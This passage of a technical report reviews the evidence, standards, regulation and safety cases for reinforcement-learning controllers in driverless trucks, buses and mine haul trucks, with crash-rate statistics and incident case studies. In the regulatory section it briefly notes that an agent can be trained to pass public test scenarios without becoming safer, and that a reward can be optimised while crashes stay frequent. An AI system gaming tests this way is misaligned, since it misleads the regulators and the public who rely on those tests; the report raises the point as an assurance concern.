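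In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained driving policies in a one-lane simulation that replayed recorded I-24 traffic. The agent received the speed and distance of the car ahead, plus information about traffic further on. In simulation, fuel use fell by over 15% in heavy stop-and-go traffic when 4% of vehicles were automated.

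On the road, the policies acted through the cars' cruise control, so they influenced speed but not steering or lane choice. This limited role and a driver ready to brake made a test in public traffic much easier to justify. Not all of the week's results came from reinforcement learning. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car with a hand-designed controller also reduced speed oscillations during the experiment.

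Even a trial of this size provides little evidence about rare crashes. If each car had driven for three hours a morning at an average of 50 km/h, the total would be 75,000 km. With no crashes over that distance, the true rate could still be as high as one crash every 25,000 km, at 95% confidence.

### Buses and mine haul trucks

There is no known published trial in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning drove a full-size bus or mine haul truck. Bus research tends to focus on timetables. For example, *Mitigating Bus Bunching with Reinforcement Learning Enhanced by Semantic Stop Embedding* (2026) uses simulated campus routes to study how long buses should wait at stops. In mining, *Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (2025) covers which trucks to send where, and its learned policy did worse than traditional rules in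 small fleets.

Bus manufacturers therefore have no physical evidence of how a learned driving policy affects standing passengers, and the loader and excavator trials cannot provide it. Mine operators also have no measurements of how such a policy performs on a long descent with a full load.

### What a few dozen runs can establish

Even a small trial can show that a simulator is wrong. Suppose a simulator predicts that a truck stops from 25 m/s in 91 metres, but ten real stops average 99 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The true average is then between about 97 and 101 metres, at 95% confidence, so ten runs are enough to show that the simulator underestimates the stopping distance. Engineers can then correct the braking model and the runtime safety check. They would have to repeat the stops on a wet road and with other loads.

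Estimating failure rates requires far more data. The loader's 23 successes at 28° and 31° are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%, and even 300 successes in a row would be compatible with a rate of up to 1%. Runs on the same day with the same machine and surface also provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

Supervised trials can undercount the collisions a policy would cause, because a safety driver may brake before one happens. Engineers should record every intervention and replay the moments before it in a simulator checked against the real vehicle. Only fleets in regular service drive far enough to estimate the rate of rare crashes directly.

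## Records of driverless trucks, buses and mine fleets in service

Several companies now carry freight with nobody at the wheel. Their crash records are direct evidence about reinforcement learning only if the developers used it to train the software that drives the trucks. Developers disclose this mostly in blog posts, product pages and job adverts, which are often vague about what is already on the road.

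### Which fleets use reinforcement learning

Torc, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, makes the clearest claim to use reinforcement learning. It describes its driving software as "reinforcement-learned", with hand-written rules as guardrails in case the learned part breaks the basic rules of driving. Torc trains the software in simulated traffic built from recordings, where engineers can gradually make the other drivers more aggressive. Torc plans to launch its product in 2027, so it has no commercial driverless record yet.

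Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, uses a related method. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes a planner that, many times a second, proposes many possible paths, scores them and starts to follow the best one. Fixed rules exclude paths that a truck could not physically drive and enforce requirements such as staying on the roadway. The planner learns most of its scoring from recordings of expert human drivers through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that makes the drivers' behaviour the most probable choice, rather than using a reward that engineers chose. Aurora also has people label simulated versions of situations too rare for expert recordings to cover.

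Aurora's *AI Transparency* presents this as an approach the company has used on the road for years. An Aurora job advert goes further by seeking an engineer to develop onboard planning models trained with imitation and reinforcement learning. The advert shows that Aurora wants to build such models, but its trucks may or may not already carry one.

Kodiak, another Texas operator, says its planner considers several actions in parallel. The company has also advertised for an engineer to add learned models to that planner, but it doesn't mention reinforcement learning in either the planner description or the job advertisement.

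Waabi, a Canadian company, relies heavily on learning in simulation. FreightWaves contrasts Waabi's commitment to end-to-end AI with Aurora's mix of learning and rules. In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Waabi researchers used reinforcement learning to train a planner in simulated traffic, where each decision changes what happens next. The paper is good evidence of what Waabi researches, but weaker evidence of what controls its trucks. Waabi is not among the four companies (Aurora, Kodiak, Gatik and Bot Auto) that *Driverless trucks can save lives on America's roads* (Black, 2026) names as having begun commercial freight runs without drivers by June 2026.

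Torc and Waabi, the two developers with the clearest links to reinforcement learning, had no commercial driverless record by mid-2026. Aurora's and Kodiak's records are only indirect evidence of how safely a controller trained with reinforcement learning would drive.

### Aurora's half-million miles

Aurora began driverless deliveries at the end of April 2025. By then, its trucks had driven three million miles under supervision, according to Aurora (2025). The company started with a narrow operational design domain and widened it in stages. Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that the trucks had covered just over 20,000 driverless miles by the end of June, all by day and in clear weather, and that the company added night driving in July.

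Aurora's driverless trucks had covered 100,000 miles by early October 2025 (Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025)). They were not yet running in rain or high wind, pending a software release planned for January 2026 (FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*). The trucks passed 250,000 miles that January (Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026)) and had covered nearly 440,000 by the end of June (Arizona Technology Council's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks in U.S. to meet customer demand*). *Driverless trucks move beyond trials* (Nordqvist, 2026) put the total above 500,000 in early October 2026.

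A single mileage total does not show how little of the driving took place in harder conditions. Suppose rain fell during 5% of the 250,000 miles driven since January. Even with no crashes in those 12,500 miles, the true crash rate in rain could still be as high as one every 4,200 miles, at 95% confidence.

"Driverless" also needs a definition. About two weeks after the launch, Paccar, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer back in the cab. Aurora replied in 2025 that the request concerned prototype parts in the base vehicle, that it did not consider an observer necessary for safety, and that the observer would not drive. It therefore counts these miles as driverless. This fairly describes who was driving, but it does not show how the operation would have coped with an empty cab, for instance after a tyre failure. TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026)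 reports that, as of July 2026, Paccar still had no plans to take people out of its autonomous trucks.

Aurora has since moved to trucks made by International. Its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says these trucks can run without the "partner-requested observer". Nordqvist notes that even on the newer trucks, roadside-assistance staff have sometimes ridden in a rear seat without supervising the driving.

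Aurora told investors on 23 September that trucks serving some customers were running at an annualised rate of over 225,000 miles each, or about 616 miles a day. But if the fleet's total was only slightly above 500,000 miles on that date, all the trucks together had averaged about 700 driverless miles a day since the end of June. TTNews reported that Aurora had 25 trucks operating in July, so the annualised rate must describe a few trucks, short periods, or some miles with a driver. It is a reasonable indication of what a truck can do, but multiplying it by the size of the fleet would greatly overstate the experience Aurora has gained so far.

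### Kodiak, Gatik and Einride

In one of its two operations, Kodiak supplies driverless trucks to Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports 35 trucks and more than 40,000 hours of service by the end of June, with nobody in the cab. The roads are narrow and often unpaved, with gates and cattle guards. Kodiak has adapted the software for three-trailer combinations about 50 metres long.

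Kodiak's record is given in hours, which makes it hard to compare with Aurora's. At an average of 10 mph, 40,000 hours would be 400,000 miles, and at 25 mph it would be 1 million miles. Time spent waiting to load would reduce either figure.

In September 2026, Kodiak's trucks still carried an observer on the 219-mile highway route between Dallas and Houston, and the company planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. The trucks had driven more than 3.5 million autonomous miles on that route since 2019 with safety drivers aboard, and by September they were completing deliveries without the observer taking control. This record does not include any crashes that the people on board prevented.

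Gatik runs smaller box trucks over short distances between shops and warehouses. Black rode in one for eight miles with nobody behind the wheel and Gatik's chief engineer in the middle seat. Black reports that Gatik's trucks had been in no traffic accidents, but calculating an accident rate would require the distance they had driven.

Einride's truck for the supermarket chain Lidl has no cab for a driver. *Lidl and Einride put Germany’s first cab-less electric truck on public roads* (Salisbury, 2026) describes its daily deliveries near Kassel from a distribution centre to a nearby shop, under a permit from Germany's motor transport authority. A short fixed route makes the operational design domain much easier to specify, but one truck covering 100 miles a day would drive only 36,500 miles a year. Einride also promotes AI for scheduling its fleet, which is separate from the driving software.

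### How many miles without a death

The calculation used for the junction tests also applies to miles driven. A fleet needs to drive about 3/*r* miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate of fatal crashes is below *r* per mile.

Black counts slightly more than 3,600 fatal crashes in 2024 involving US trucks over 19,500 pounds (8.8 tonnes). Large trucks drive roughly 330 billion miles a year, according to federal estimates, which works out to one fatal crash about every 92 million miles. A driverless fleet would therefore need to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock reached the same figure in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study of automated cars, because the US death rate per mile for all traffic was similar.

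The result is approximate because the mileage includes trucks of 10,000 pounds and up. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, cites over 5,000 trucking-related deaths a year, probably because that count also includes lighter trucks. With 5,000 deaths and the same number of deaths per crash as in Black's data, the required distance falls to about 225 million miles. But motorways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so a fair comparison for a fleet that drives almost entirely on interstates would use a lower crash rate and require more miles.

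Aurora's 500,000 miles are less than 0.2% of 275 million. They included no fatal crash, which shows only that the true rate of fatal crashes is below one in about 167,000 miles. That limit is 550 times the rate for human drivers. The trucks may be far safer than the limit, but 500,000 miles are too few to show it.

The table gives the distance needed for three claims. The last column assumes that Aurora reaches its target of 200 trucks and that each covers 225,000 miles a year.

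| Claim | Rate for human-driven trucks | Miles needed without such a crash | Time for 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer police-reported crashes | 1 per 660,000 miles | 2 million | 16 days |
| Fewer fatal crashes, whoever caused them | 1 per 92 million miles | 275 million | 6 years |
| Fewer fatal crashes caused by the truck | 1 per 470 million miles | 1.4 billion | 31 years |

The first row uses a rounded federal estimate of half a million police-reported crashes a year. These crashes are frequent enough to give early evidence, but they predict deaths imperfectly, because an automated truck might avoid all minor scrapes in car parks and still fail to detect a stopped vehicle on a dark motorway.

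The third row matters because Aurora (2026) reports "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions", which leaves out any collision that the company attributes to someone else. This is arguably reasonable, since a truck can do little about a car that runs into its trailer, but the human record has to be filtered in the same way. In Black's analysis, about 800 of the 4,100 people killed died in crashes for which truck drivers were likely responsible. If the same proportion applies to crashes, the rate to beat is about a fifth as high and the distance needed is about five times as long.

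Counting only collisions attributed to the driverless vehicle can also hide unsafe behaviour by a learned controller. If a truck often brakes for no reason, cars may hit it from behind, and investigators may blame the following drivers each time. The truck could then crash more often than the vehicle it replaced without having any collision attributed to it.

### A new version in the middle of the count

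With 200 trucks, Aurora would need about six years to cover 275 million miles, and it will change its software during that time. Miles driven with an old version count as evidence for a new one only if engineers can show that the new one is at least as safe. Aurora has already added night driving, new weather conditions and new routes, and in summer 2026 it introduced a second generation of hardware on a different make of truck. If only miles driven since the end of June counted, the 500,000 miles would fall to about 60,000, some of them driven by the older trucks.

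Even a small doubt about an update can outweigh a long record. Suppose a fleet has established that its fatal-crash rate matches the human one, at one per 92 million miles. Engineers then install an update that is 99% likely to be just as safe, but has a 1% chance of containing a defect that kills someone every million miles. The expected rate is now

$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{92\text{ million}} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{1\text{ million}} \approx \frac{1}{48\text{ million}}$$

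which is nearly twice as high. The new version could drive for 100,000 miles without a death and hardly change this estimate, because even the defective version would do so about 90% of the time.

Retraining an agent makes it harder to establish whether its earlier service record still applies, because the effects of retraining are harder to trace than those of changing one line in a lane-change rule. Engineers can replay recorded journeys through the old and new versions and examine every decision that differs. However, the replay becomes unrealistic once the new version would have put the truck somewhere else, so engineers have to simulate what happens after that.

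A larger fleet accumulates evidence faster. Aurora hopes to have over 30,000 trucks by 2030. At 225,000 miles each a year, they would cover 275 million miles in about 15 days, so the company could test each software version separately. But a dangerous defect could also reach all 30,000 trucks at once. Installing a new version on a small part of the fleet first limits the harm but slows the collection of evidence.

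### Missing denominators

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required developers to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, regardless of fault. These reports are a useful check on companies' own totals. But the order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. Under the order's original terms, companies could also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. An assessor needs all three to decide whether an earlier crash is relevant to the current software.

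A usable public record would give miles by software version, road type, weather and whether anyone was aboard, and would list every collision and every stop in a live lane. Aurora and Kodiak publish some of these figures, usually when they pass a milestone. Mileage claims in press releases and shareholder letters are selective, because a company can choose whether to report hours or miles, and whether to count all collisions or only those attributed to its vehicles.

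Fong argues more broadly that the companies treat safety as a technical problem and neglect the regulation and social investment that make roads safe. The developers argue that better sensors and faster reactions will prevent crashes. Black supports them, arguing that companies need a near-spotless safety record to stay in business and that automated trucks might avoid some crashes that other drivers would otherwise cause.

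Driverless trucks eliminate driver fatigue as a cause of crashes whatever the regulations are, but somebody still has to inspect their brakes and tyres. A company's commercial interest in a good reputation is also weakest where outsiders cannot check its figures. Black attributes about 50 fatal crashes in 2024 to mechanical failures on trucks. An automated truck can suffer the same failures, without a driver to notice an odd smell or a pull to one side.

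Some road rules also assumed that a person was aboard. Drivers of stopped trucks have to place warning triangles on the road behind them, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot do. Fong reports that the US Department of Transportation recently allowed autonomous trucks to use beacons on the cab instead. If companies reported collisions with their stopped trucks separately, service records could show whether approaching drivers react as well to a beacon as to triangles.

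### The e-Palette at the Paralympics

On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette shuttle hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor, at a crossing in the athletes' village of the Tokyo Paralympics. His injuries kept him out of his match, and Toyota suspended the shuttles. They had an operator on board and were an earlier version of the bus Toyota now sells.

According to Toyota, the bus had stopped while turning right at a T-junction. The operator checked the surroundings and set it moving again. The sensors then detected Kitazono and the bus began to brake automatically. The operator also applied the emergency brake, but the bus touched him before it stopped. Akio Toyoda, then the company's president, put the speed at 1 to 2 km/h.

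At 2 km/h, the bus would stop in about 40 centimetres, assuming half a second of brake delay and a gentle deceleration of 1.5 m/s². The pedestrian was either closer than that when braking began or still walking towards the bus as it slowed. An ordinary walking pace is more than twice the speed of the bus, so his movement mattered more than the vehicle's. A safety check that measured only the distance ahead could have allowed the restart.

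The people around the bus appear to have relied on one another. The operator had checked the crossing, guides were controlling the junction, and a sighted pedestrian would probably have noticed the bus pull away. Toyota concluded that safety at a crossing without signals depended on the vehicle, its operator and the guides together. The service resumed a few days later with more guides, louder warning sounds and operators who controlled the speed by hand.

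No published evidence connects the bus's driving system to reinforcement learning, but a learned agent could easily make the same mistake. If every simulated pedestrian sees the bus and waits, the agent will learn that pulling away is safe. Developers would need to include pedestrians who do not react in the simulation, and separately test how the agent restarts after a human intervention.

### Other shuttles and full-size buses

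Abrupt braking can also injure passengers. In February 2020, a low-speed shuttle made by the French company EasyMile stopped abruptly from about 7 mph in Columbus, Ohio, and a passenger fell from a seat. NHTSA suspended passenger services with EasyMile shuttles in ten states. The stop did not prevent a collision, and a record that covered only collisions would have omitted the injury.

In October 2023, a small shuttle in Eiheiji, part of Japan's first Level 4 passenger service, touched an unoccupied bicycle beside its path. Investigators traced the contact to the camera system, which had not been trained on enough images of bicycles from that angle. The operators retrained the system and resumed the service in March 2024. An uncertainty estimate in the planner would probably not have caught this perception fault.

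Full-size buses have much less driverless service on record. From May 2023 to February 2025, the CAVForth project ran automated single-deck buses on a 14-mile route across the Forth Road Bridge near Edinburgh, at speeds of up to 50 mph. A safety driver sat at the wheel throughout, so the project produced no driverless miles. But it showed that automated buses could run a timetabled service in ordinary traffic, which shuttles at walking pace cannot. The service ended because of low passenger numbers.

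### Why driverless mines work

Mines have far more driverless heavy vehicles than roads do. The research firm GlobalData counted about 2,100 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in mid-2024, and the fleet has grown since. In May 2025, the Yimin coal mine in northern China put 100 driverless electric trucks into service. Caterpillar has reported more than 300 million km of autonomous haulage, hundreds of times Aurora's driverless distance.

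Much of the safety comes from how the site is organised. In a typical system, trucks follow routes on a surveyed map, and a central computer reserves the next stretch of road for one truck at a time, much as railway signals do. Barriers and entry procedures keep the public out. Staffed vehicles carry equipment that reports their position, so the computer can keep driverless trucks away from them. A truck stops if it loses contact with the network or detects an obstacle, and there is usually no fast traffic behind it.

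In August 2014, a driverless haul truck and a staffed water cart collided at a mine in Western Australia. According to the state mines department's incident report, the truck turned across the water cart's path at an intersection. The truck detected the cart and braked, but too late. The cart's driver had not known which way the truck would turn, although the cart had a display intended to show this. The department also found that the mine had not properly managed changes to the roads in its control system.

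The remedy was largely organisational, with better control of changes to the digital map and with training and displays that let drivers see where the trucks are about to go. A better obstacle detector might have reduced the impact, but it would not have alerted the driver to the turn. A learned controller can likewise make a decision that is correct on the map it receives but surprises someone who has a different understanding of the road.

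In February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, also in Western Australia, hit a parked truck at low speed. Press reports linked the collision to a loss of Wi-Fi, and the state regulator made enquiries. Fortescue replied that the autonomous system had not failed. The software on the truck may not have failed, but a site that depends on a wireless network to keep trucks apart has to treat the network and the procedure for restarting after an outage as part of the safety system.

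Public roads lack these controls. Car drivers do not carry transponders or reserve the next 200 metres of motorway, and no dispatcher can close the road when it rains. Stopping is also more dangerous when traffic approaches from behind at 110 km/h. A mine truck may drive a million kilometres without meeting a cyclist, so that distance provides no evidence about how it would behave around one.

Kodiak's oilfield trucks meet less traffic than they would on a motorway, but in a less controlled setting than a closed mine. The company has not treated its oilfield experience as sufficient for the interstate. After more than 40,000 hours with empty cabs in the Permian Basin, it still kept an observer in the trucks it was preparing for the road between Dallas and Houston.

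## Standards, laws and published safety cases

Kodiak will not run trucks on the highway with no one in the cab until it has completed a safety case for that operation, although no US federal law requires one. Most of the detailed guidance on what a developer should show comes from voluntary standards, which cover different ways a truck can be dangerous.

### Faults in the electronics

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Since 2018 it has applied to trucks and buses as well as cars. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily a person could prevent the harm. A sudden full steering command on a motorway gets the worst rating on all three because it can kill, trucks spend much of their time on motorways, and a driverless truck has nobody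 aboard to correct it. These ratings lead to ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four integrity levels. On a bus, an unnecessary hard stop needs its own rating because it can injure standing passengers.

For a learned controller, this work covers the computer and its connections. It should detect a memory error that alters one of the network's weights, or a stale steering command. But if the computer runs the trained network correctly and the truck still hits a stopped car, there is no malfunction to detect.

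Engineers may also split a requirement between two sufficiently independent components, for example by assigning ASIL D to a runtime safety check and no integrity level to the agent. This design is sensible, but the agent's decisions have no assurance in situations that the check does not cover.

### Hazards without a fault

The stopped-car crash belongs under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate. Developers sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives icy roads as an example of a known hazard, and Aurora keeps its trucks off them. Its example of an unknown hazard is wind-turbine blades on an oversized trailer, for a developer who had never thought of such loads. The developer's job is to find the unknown hazards and then fix or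 avoid them. Developers have to repeat some of the sorting each time they retrain a learned agent, because scenarios already marked as safe may no longer be safe.

ISO 21448 also requires developers to set a criterion for acceptable risk, such as a maximum collision rate, but leaves the figure to them. The standard does not ensure that the agent's reward matches this criterion. An agent could perfectly optimise a reward that includes the €1,000 collision penalty used by Pathare and colleagues and still crash far more often than any sensible criterion would allow.

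### Components that learn

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI components in road vehicles. It requires developers to write safety requirements for the component, show that its data covers the operational design domain, analyse its errors and monitor it after release.

The guidance on data fits supervised learning best, where people collect and label examples before training starts. A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own data by driving. If it learns early to stay in the right-hand lane, it will collect little experience of the left-hand one, however much traffic the simulator puts there. An assessor would therefore need a record of the states the agent visited, as well as the simulator's settings. The specification offers little help with judging a reward, so developers need separate assurance methods for that.

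### The whole safety case

UL 4600 covers the whole safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It consists largely of topics the safety case must address, including machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. A developer must explain why a topic does not apply before leaving it out, which makes oversights less likely. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and no minimum number of test miles. It requires an independent assessment, though the assessor may work for the same company as the developer.

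ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the same subject from an engineering perspective. It gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated vehicles and on assembling the results into a safety case. A developer using either document still has to decide how much evidence about a learned policy is enough.

Autonomous earth-moving and mining machines have their own standard, ISO 17757. It covers the site as well as the vehicle, including access to the autonomous area, positioning, loss of communication and remote stopping. Driverless mines depend mostly on these controls. The standard has no specific test for a policy learned from reward, so a mine operator could have excellent barriers and radios but know very little about how the policy behaves on a wet ramp.

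### What the law requires

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rules | Safety case | Reviewer before use |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Not required | None; manufacturers certify their own vehicles |
| California | Required for driverless operation, under the state's 2025 proposal | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Required by the draft | National approval authority or its technical service |
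| EU rules on fully automated vehicles | Not by that name, but similar documentation | National approval authority or its technical service |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Not required; a technical file with a risk assessment | An outside body for some learned safety functions |

US federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, but not driving decisions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *America Leads* (2026), a strategy released on 3 September, describes the department's plans up to 2030 but creates no new binding obligations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Lockridge's *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026) reports that the federal trucking regulator is still developing its proposed rules for operating, inspecting and maintaining automated trucks.

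NHTSA also plans to seek comments on how to assess automated driving. In its entry in the regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website, the agency anticipates tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Repeatable tests are fair to manufacturers but easy to train for. If the scenarios are public, a developer can train the agent on them in simulation until it passes, without making it safer in other situations. Regulators would therefore need to keep some variations of the scenarios secret.

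Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026) reports that a US House committee passed a bill in the spring that would require a manufacturer-led safety case for autonomous trucks instead of a federal safety standard. Texas, where Aurora and Kodiak do most of their driverless work, requires state authorisation under a 2025 law, but the state relies largely on each company's own statements that its vehicles meet the conditions.

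California used to bar autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) from testing on its public roads. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the state had begun issuing permits for heavy trucks, with Aurora and Kodiak among the first recipients. Kodiak (2026) describes its permit as "drivered", so a person stays at the wheel. The DMV's 2025 proposal would have required companies to test with a driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service.

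The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have sued the DMV over the new rules. The union has long campaigned for a trained person in every heavy autonomous truck, to protect jobs and safety. A safety case can address the safety concern but not the loss of jobs.

The UN rules matter in countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June. A UN regulation enters into force at least six months after countries receive notice of it, so this one could not have applied before the end of 2026. Under the draft, the manufacturer must have a safety case and a safety management system, both of which the approval authority audits, and must report on safety once vehicles are in service.

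The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles, including trucks and buses, since 2022. Authorities examine the manufacturer's safety concept and management system and run tests, so they see evidence that a US regulator might see only after a crash. However, a few days of track tests sample only a tiny part of a learned policy's behaviour.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which will apply to mine trucks, requires an outside body to examine safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. It is unclear whether this covers a network that stops learning before the truck leaves the factory. Even if it does, a manufacturer could probably avoid having a tactical agent examined by leaving emergency braking to a conventional system, because the agent would then not perform the safety function.

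### What Aurora has published

The main claim of Aurora's safety case is that "Aurora’s self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads" (Aurora, 2023). Five claims support it. Three are that the vehicle is safe in normal driving, when something fails, and despite misuse and unavoidable events. The other two are that the company corrects the safety problems it finds and that it is trustworthy. Slides by Aurora (2024) divide these into 460 smaller claims, 239 about normal driving and 45 about faults.

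Aurora explained when it introduced the framework that the evidence for a claim can be a test result, a peer review, an audit or an assessment. In one published example, Aurora's engineers used simulation to recreate fatal collisions involving human-driven heavy trucks on the route between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. The simulated Aurora Driver avoided the collision in all 29 cases where it could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash.

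That is good evidence that the system avoids some typical human errors. However, 29 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, at 95% confidence. More importantly, the sample contains only crashes that happened to human drivers. An automated truck may have crashes that a person would easily have avoided, such as the one in which TuSimple's truck executed an old steering command, and no archive of human crashes would include them.

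Aurora has not published most of the evidence. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the first public version of the framework contained the top four levels of claims. The 2025 safety report mentions a threshold for acceptable performance but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot tell how safe a vehicle must be for Aurora to consider it "acceptably safe".

The report discloses more about how Aurora makes decisions. If a requirement fails its test, the company's Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, can have the risk resolved or reduced, or accept it. Aurora has to accept some risks, since no truck is perfectly safe. But a completed safety case may therefore include failed requirements, and a reader needs to know which ones.

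### What "93% complete" measures

Kodiak (2026) reported that its safety case for long-haul driverless trucks was 93% ready at the end of August, up from 84% in February. The figure is the share of claims and evidence that are "materially complete". Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) points out that this is an internal measure of what the company considers complete. The figure had reached 99% by the end of October, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026).

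Kodiak's 93% figure measures progress on its safety case. It does not measure how safe the truck is or how much risk Kodiak has removed. If a safety case had 500 equally weighted items, 35 would be unfinished at 93%, whether all they lacked was signatures or one of them was the evidence that the truck recognises a stopped vehicle at night. The percentage could also fall as the truck got safer, if engineers discovered a new hazard and added claims about it.

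The last few per cent can take months. Aurora reported 97% on a similar measure at the end of October 2024 and began its driverless service six months later.

Kodiak's description of its risk calculation is more informative. *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* (Smith) explains that the company estimates how often a truck meets each type of scenario, how likely a collision is when it does, and how severe the collision would be. For example, if a truck meets a stalled vehicle in its lane once every 10,000 miles and hits one in 100,000 of them, this scenario contributes one collision per billion miles. To support the one-in-100,000 figure, engineers would need about 300,000 simulated encounters without a collision, and a simulator that reproduces the sensors' mistakes.

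Kodiak tests its driving system with a program called BreakPoint, which adds realistic errors to the system's internal signals and searches for combinations that cause a crash. Kodiak used it to find that the perception system could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles on the industrial routes. Smith estimates that this problem would have taken tens of thousands of miles of driving to appear on the road. The same technique would suit a learned policy, because it can find states in which the policy assigns high confidence to a wrong action. Smith gives no resulting collision rates, so readers can evaluate the test method but not how safe the truck is.

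### Who should check the safety case

Aurora and Kodiak decide for themselves when their safety cases are complete. It makes sense for developers to do much of this work, because they know the system best, they change the software often, and an outside review of every update could delay a fix for a known hazard. Publishing a full safety case would also reveal trade secrets and possibly weaknesses that an attacker could use. If a company's own leaders sign the decision, the company cannot easily blame an auditor after a crash.

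The case for independent review is that the people who approve a launch also benefit from it. Aurora (2022) describes a review board of executives who can approve or reject safety cases, and the same executives answer to investors about launch dates. Engineers who review their own system may also miss the hazards they missed when building it. For example, a team that did not think of a stationary car when designing the training may not think of one when reviewing the tests. Torc has made third-party endorsement a condition of driverless deployment.

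Aurora has also used outside reviewers. In 2024 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's safety management system. In 2026 the consultancy Edge Case spent three months reviewing the whole structure of the safety case and a sample of its claims, which Edge Case chose independently. It found the case well structured, in line with industry practice and supported by evidence.

Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case states that he has no role in choosing projects or influencing reports, which may well be true, but a review by a regulator with no such tie would be more convincing. Reviewing only a sample of claims can also miss flaws. If a reviewer picked 50 of 500 claims at random, each flawed claim would have a 90% chance of going unexamined. Reviewers can do better by choosing the most important claims, but readers cannot judge that choice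 unless the reviewer publishes it.

Even an independent reviewer needs a sound method for evaluating a safety case. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, considers these methods underdeveloped and proposes an assessment in three stages. Outside review seems worth requiring for the first driverless launch and for major changes such as a retrained agent, while the developer reviews routine updates. The outside reviewer should be able to run new tests, because someone who only reads the developer's documents will mostly find gaps in the documents.

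### What conformity can show

An audit can establish that a company looked for hazards, tested its requirements, controlled its software versions and recorded who accepted each remaining risk. The robotaxi company Waymo (2025) describes one of its TÜV SÜD audits as verifying "methods and processes". Such audits are valuable because a disciplined process catches many ordinary mistakes, such as a missing timestamp check.

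A good process cannot guarantee that a learned policy behaves safely. Two companies could follow the same standards equally well and train different agents, one that brakes for a stopped car in heavy rain and one that does not. If neither company tested that situation, both could pass the audit. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) treats procedural support as one of two things to assess for each claim. For a claim about an agent's driving, the other has to include test results from the exact version that will control the truck.

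## A worked assurance argument for a learned truck controller

A safety case must connect a claim about a truck on the road to what engineers did while building its agent and what they measured afterwards. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) structures this work in six stages, each of which produces evidence and part of the argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

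The top claim in AMLAS is that a component meets its allocated safety requirements in a defined environment. This claim rests on an explicit assumption that the safety analysis of the whole vehicle has found the right requirements. An agent could therefore satisfy every AMLAS claim and still be dangerous if, for example, no requirement covered stopped cars.

York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy lists published examples of AMLAS, including a satellite system for detecting wildfires and an emergency braking system for pedestrians. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) applies the method to an object detector for automated driving. Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a version adapted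 to agents that learn by acting.

### Six stages with a simulator instead of a dataset

| Stage | AMLAS, with a dataset | AMLAS-RL, with a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Engineers allocate some of the vehicle's safety requirements to the component | No change |
| Requirements | They turn these into limits on outputs, such as missed pedestrians | They set limits on behaviour over a whole drive |
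| Data management | They collect and check data for training, testing and verification | They write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan |
| Learning | They train a model and record their design choices | They also design the reward and record it |
| Verification | They test the model on data kept back from development | A separate team carries out the verification plan and measures safety directly, not through the reward |
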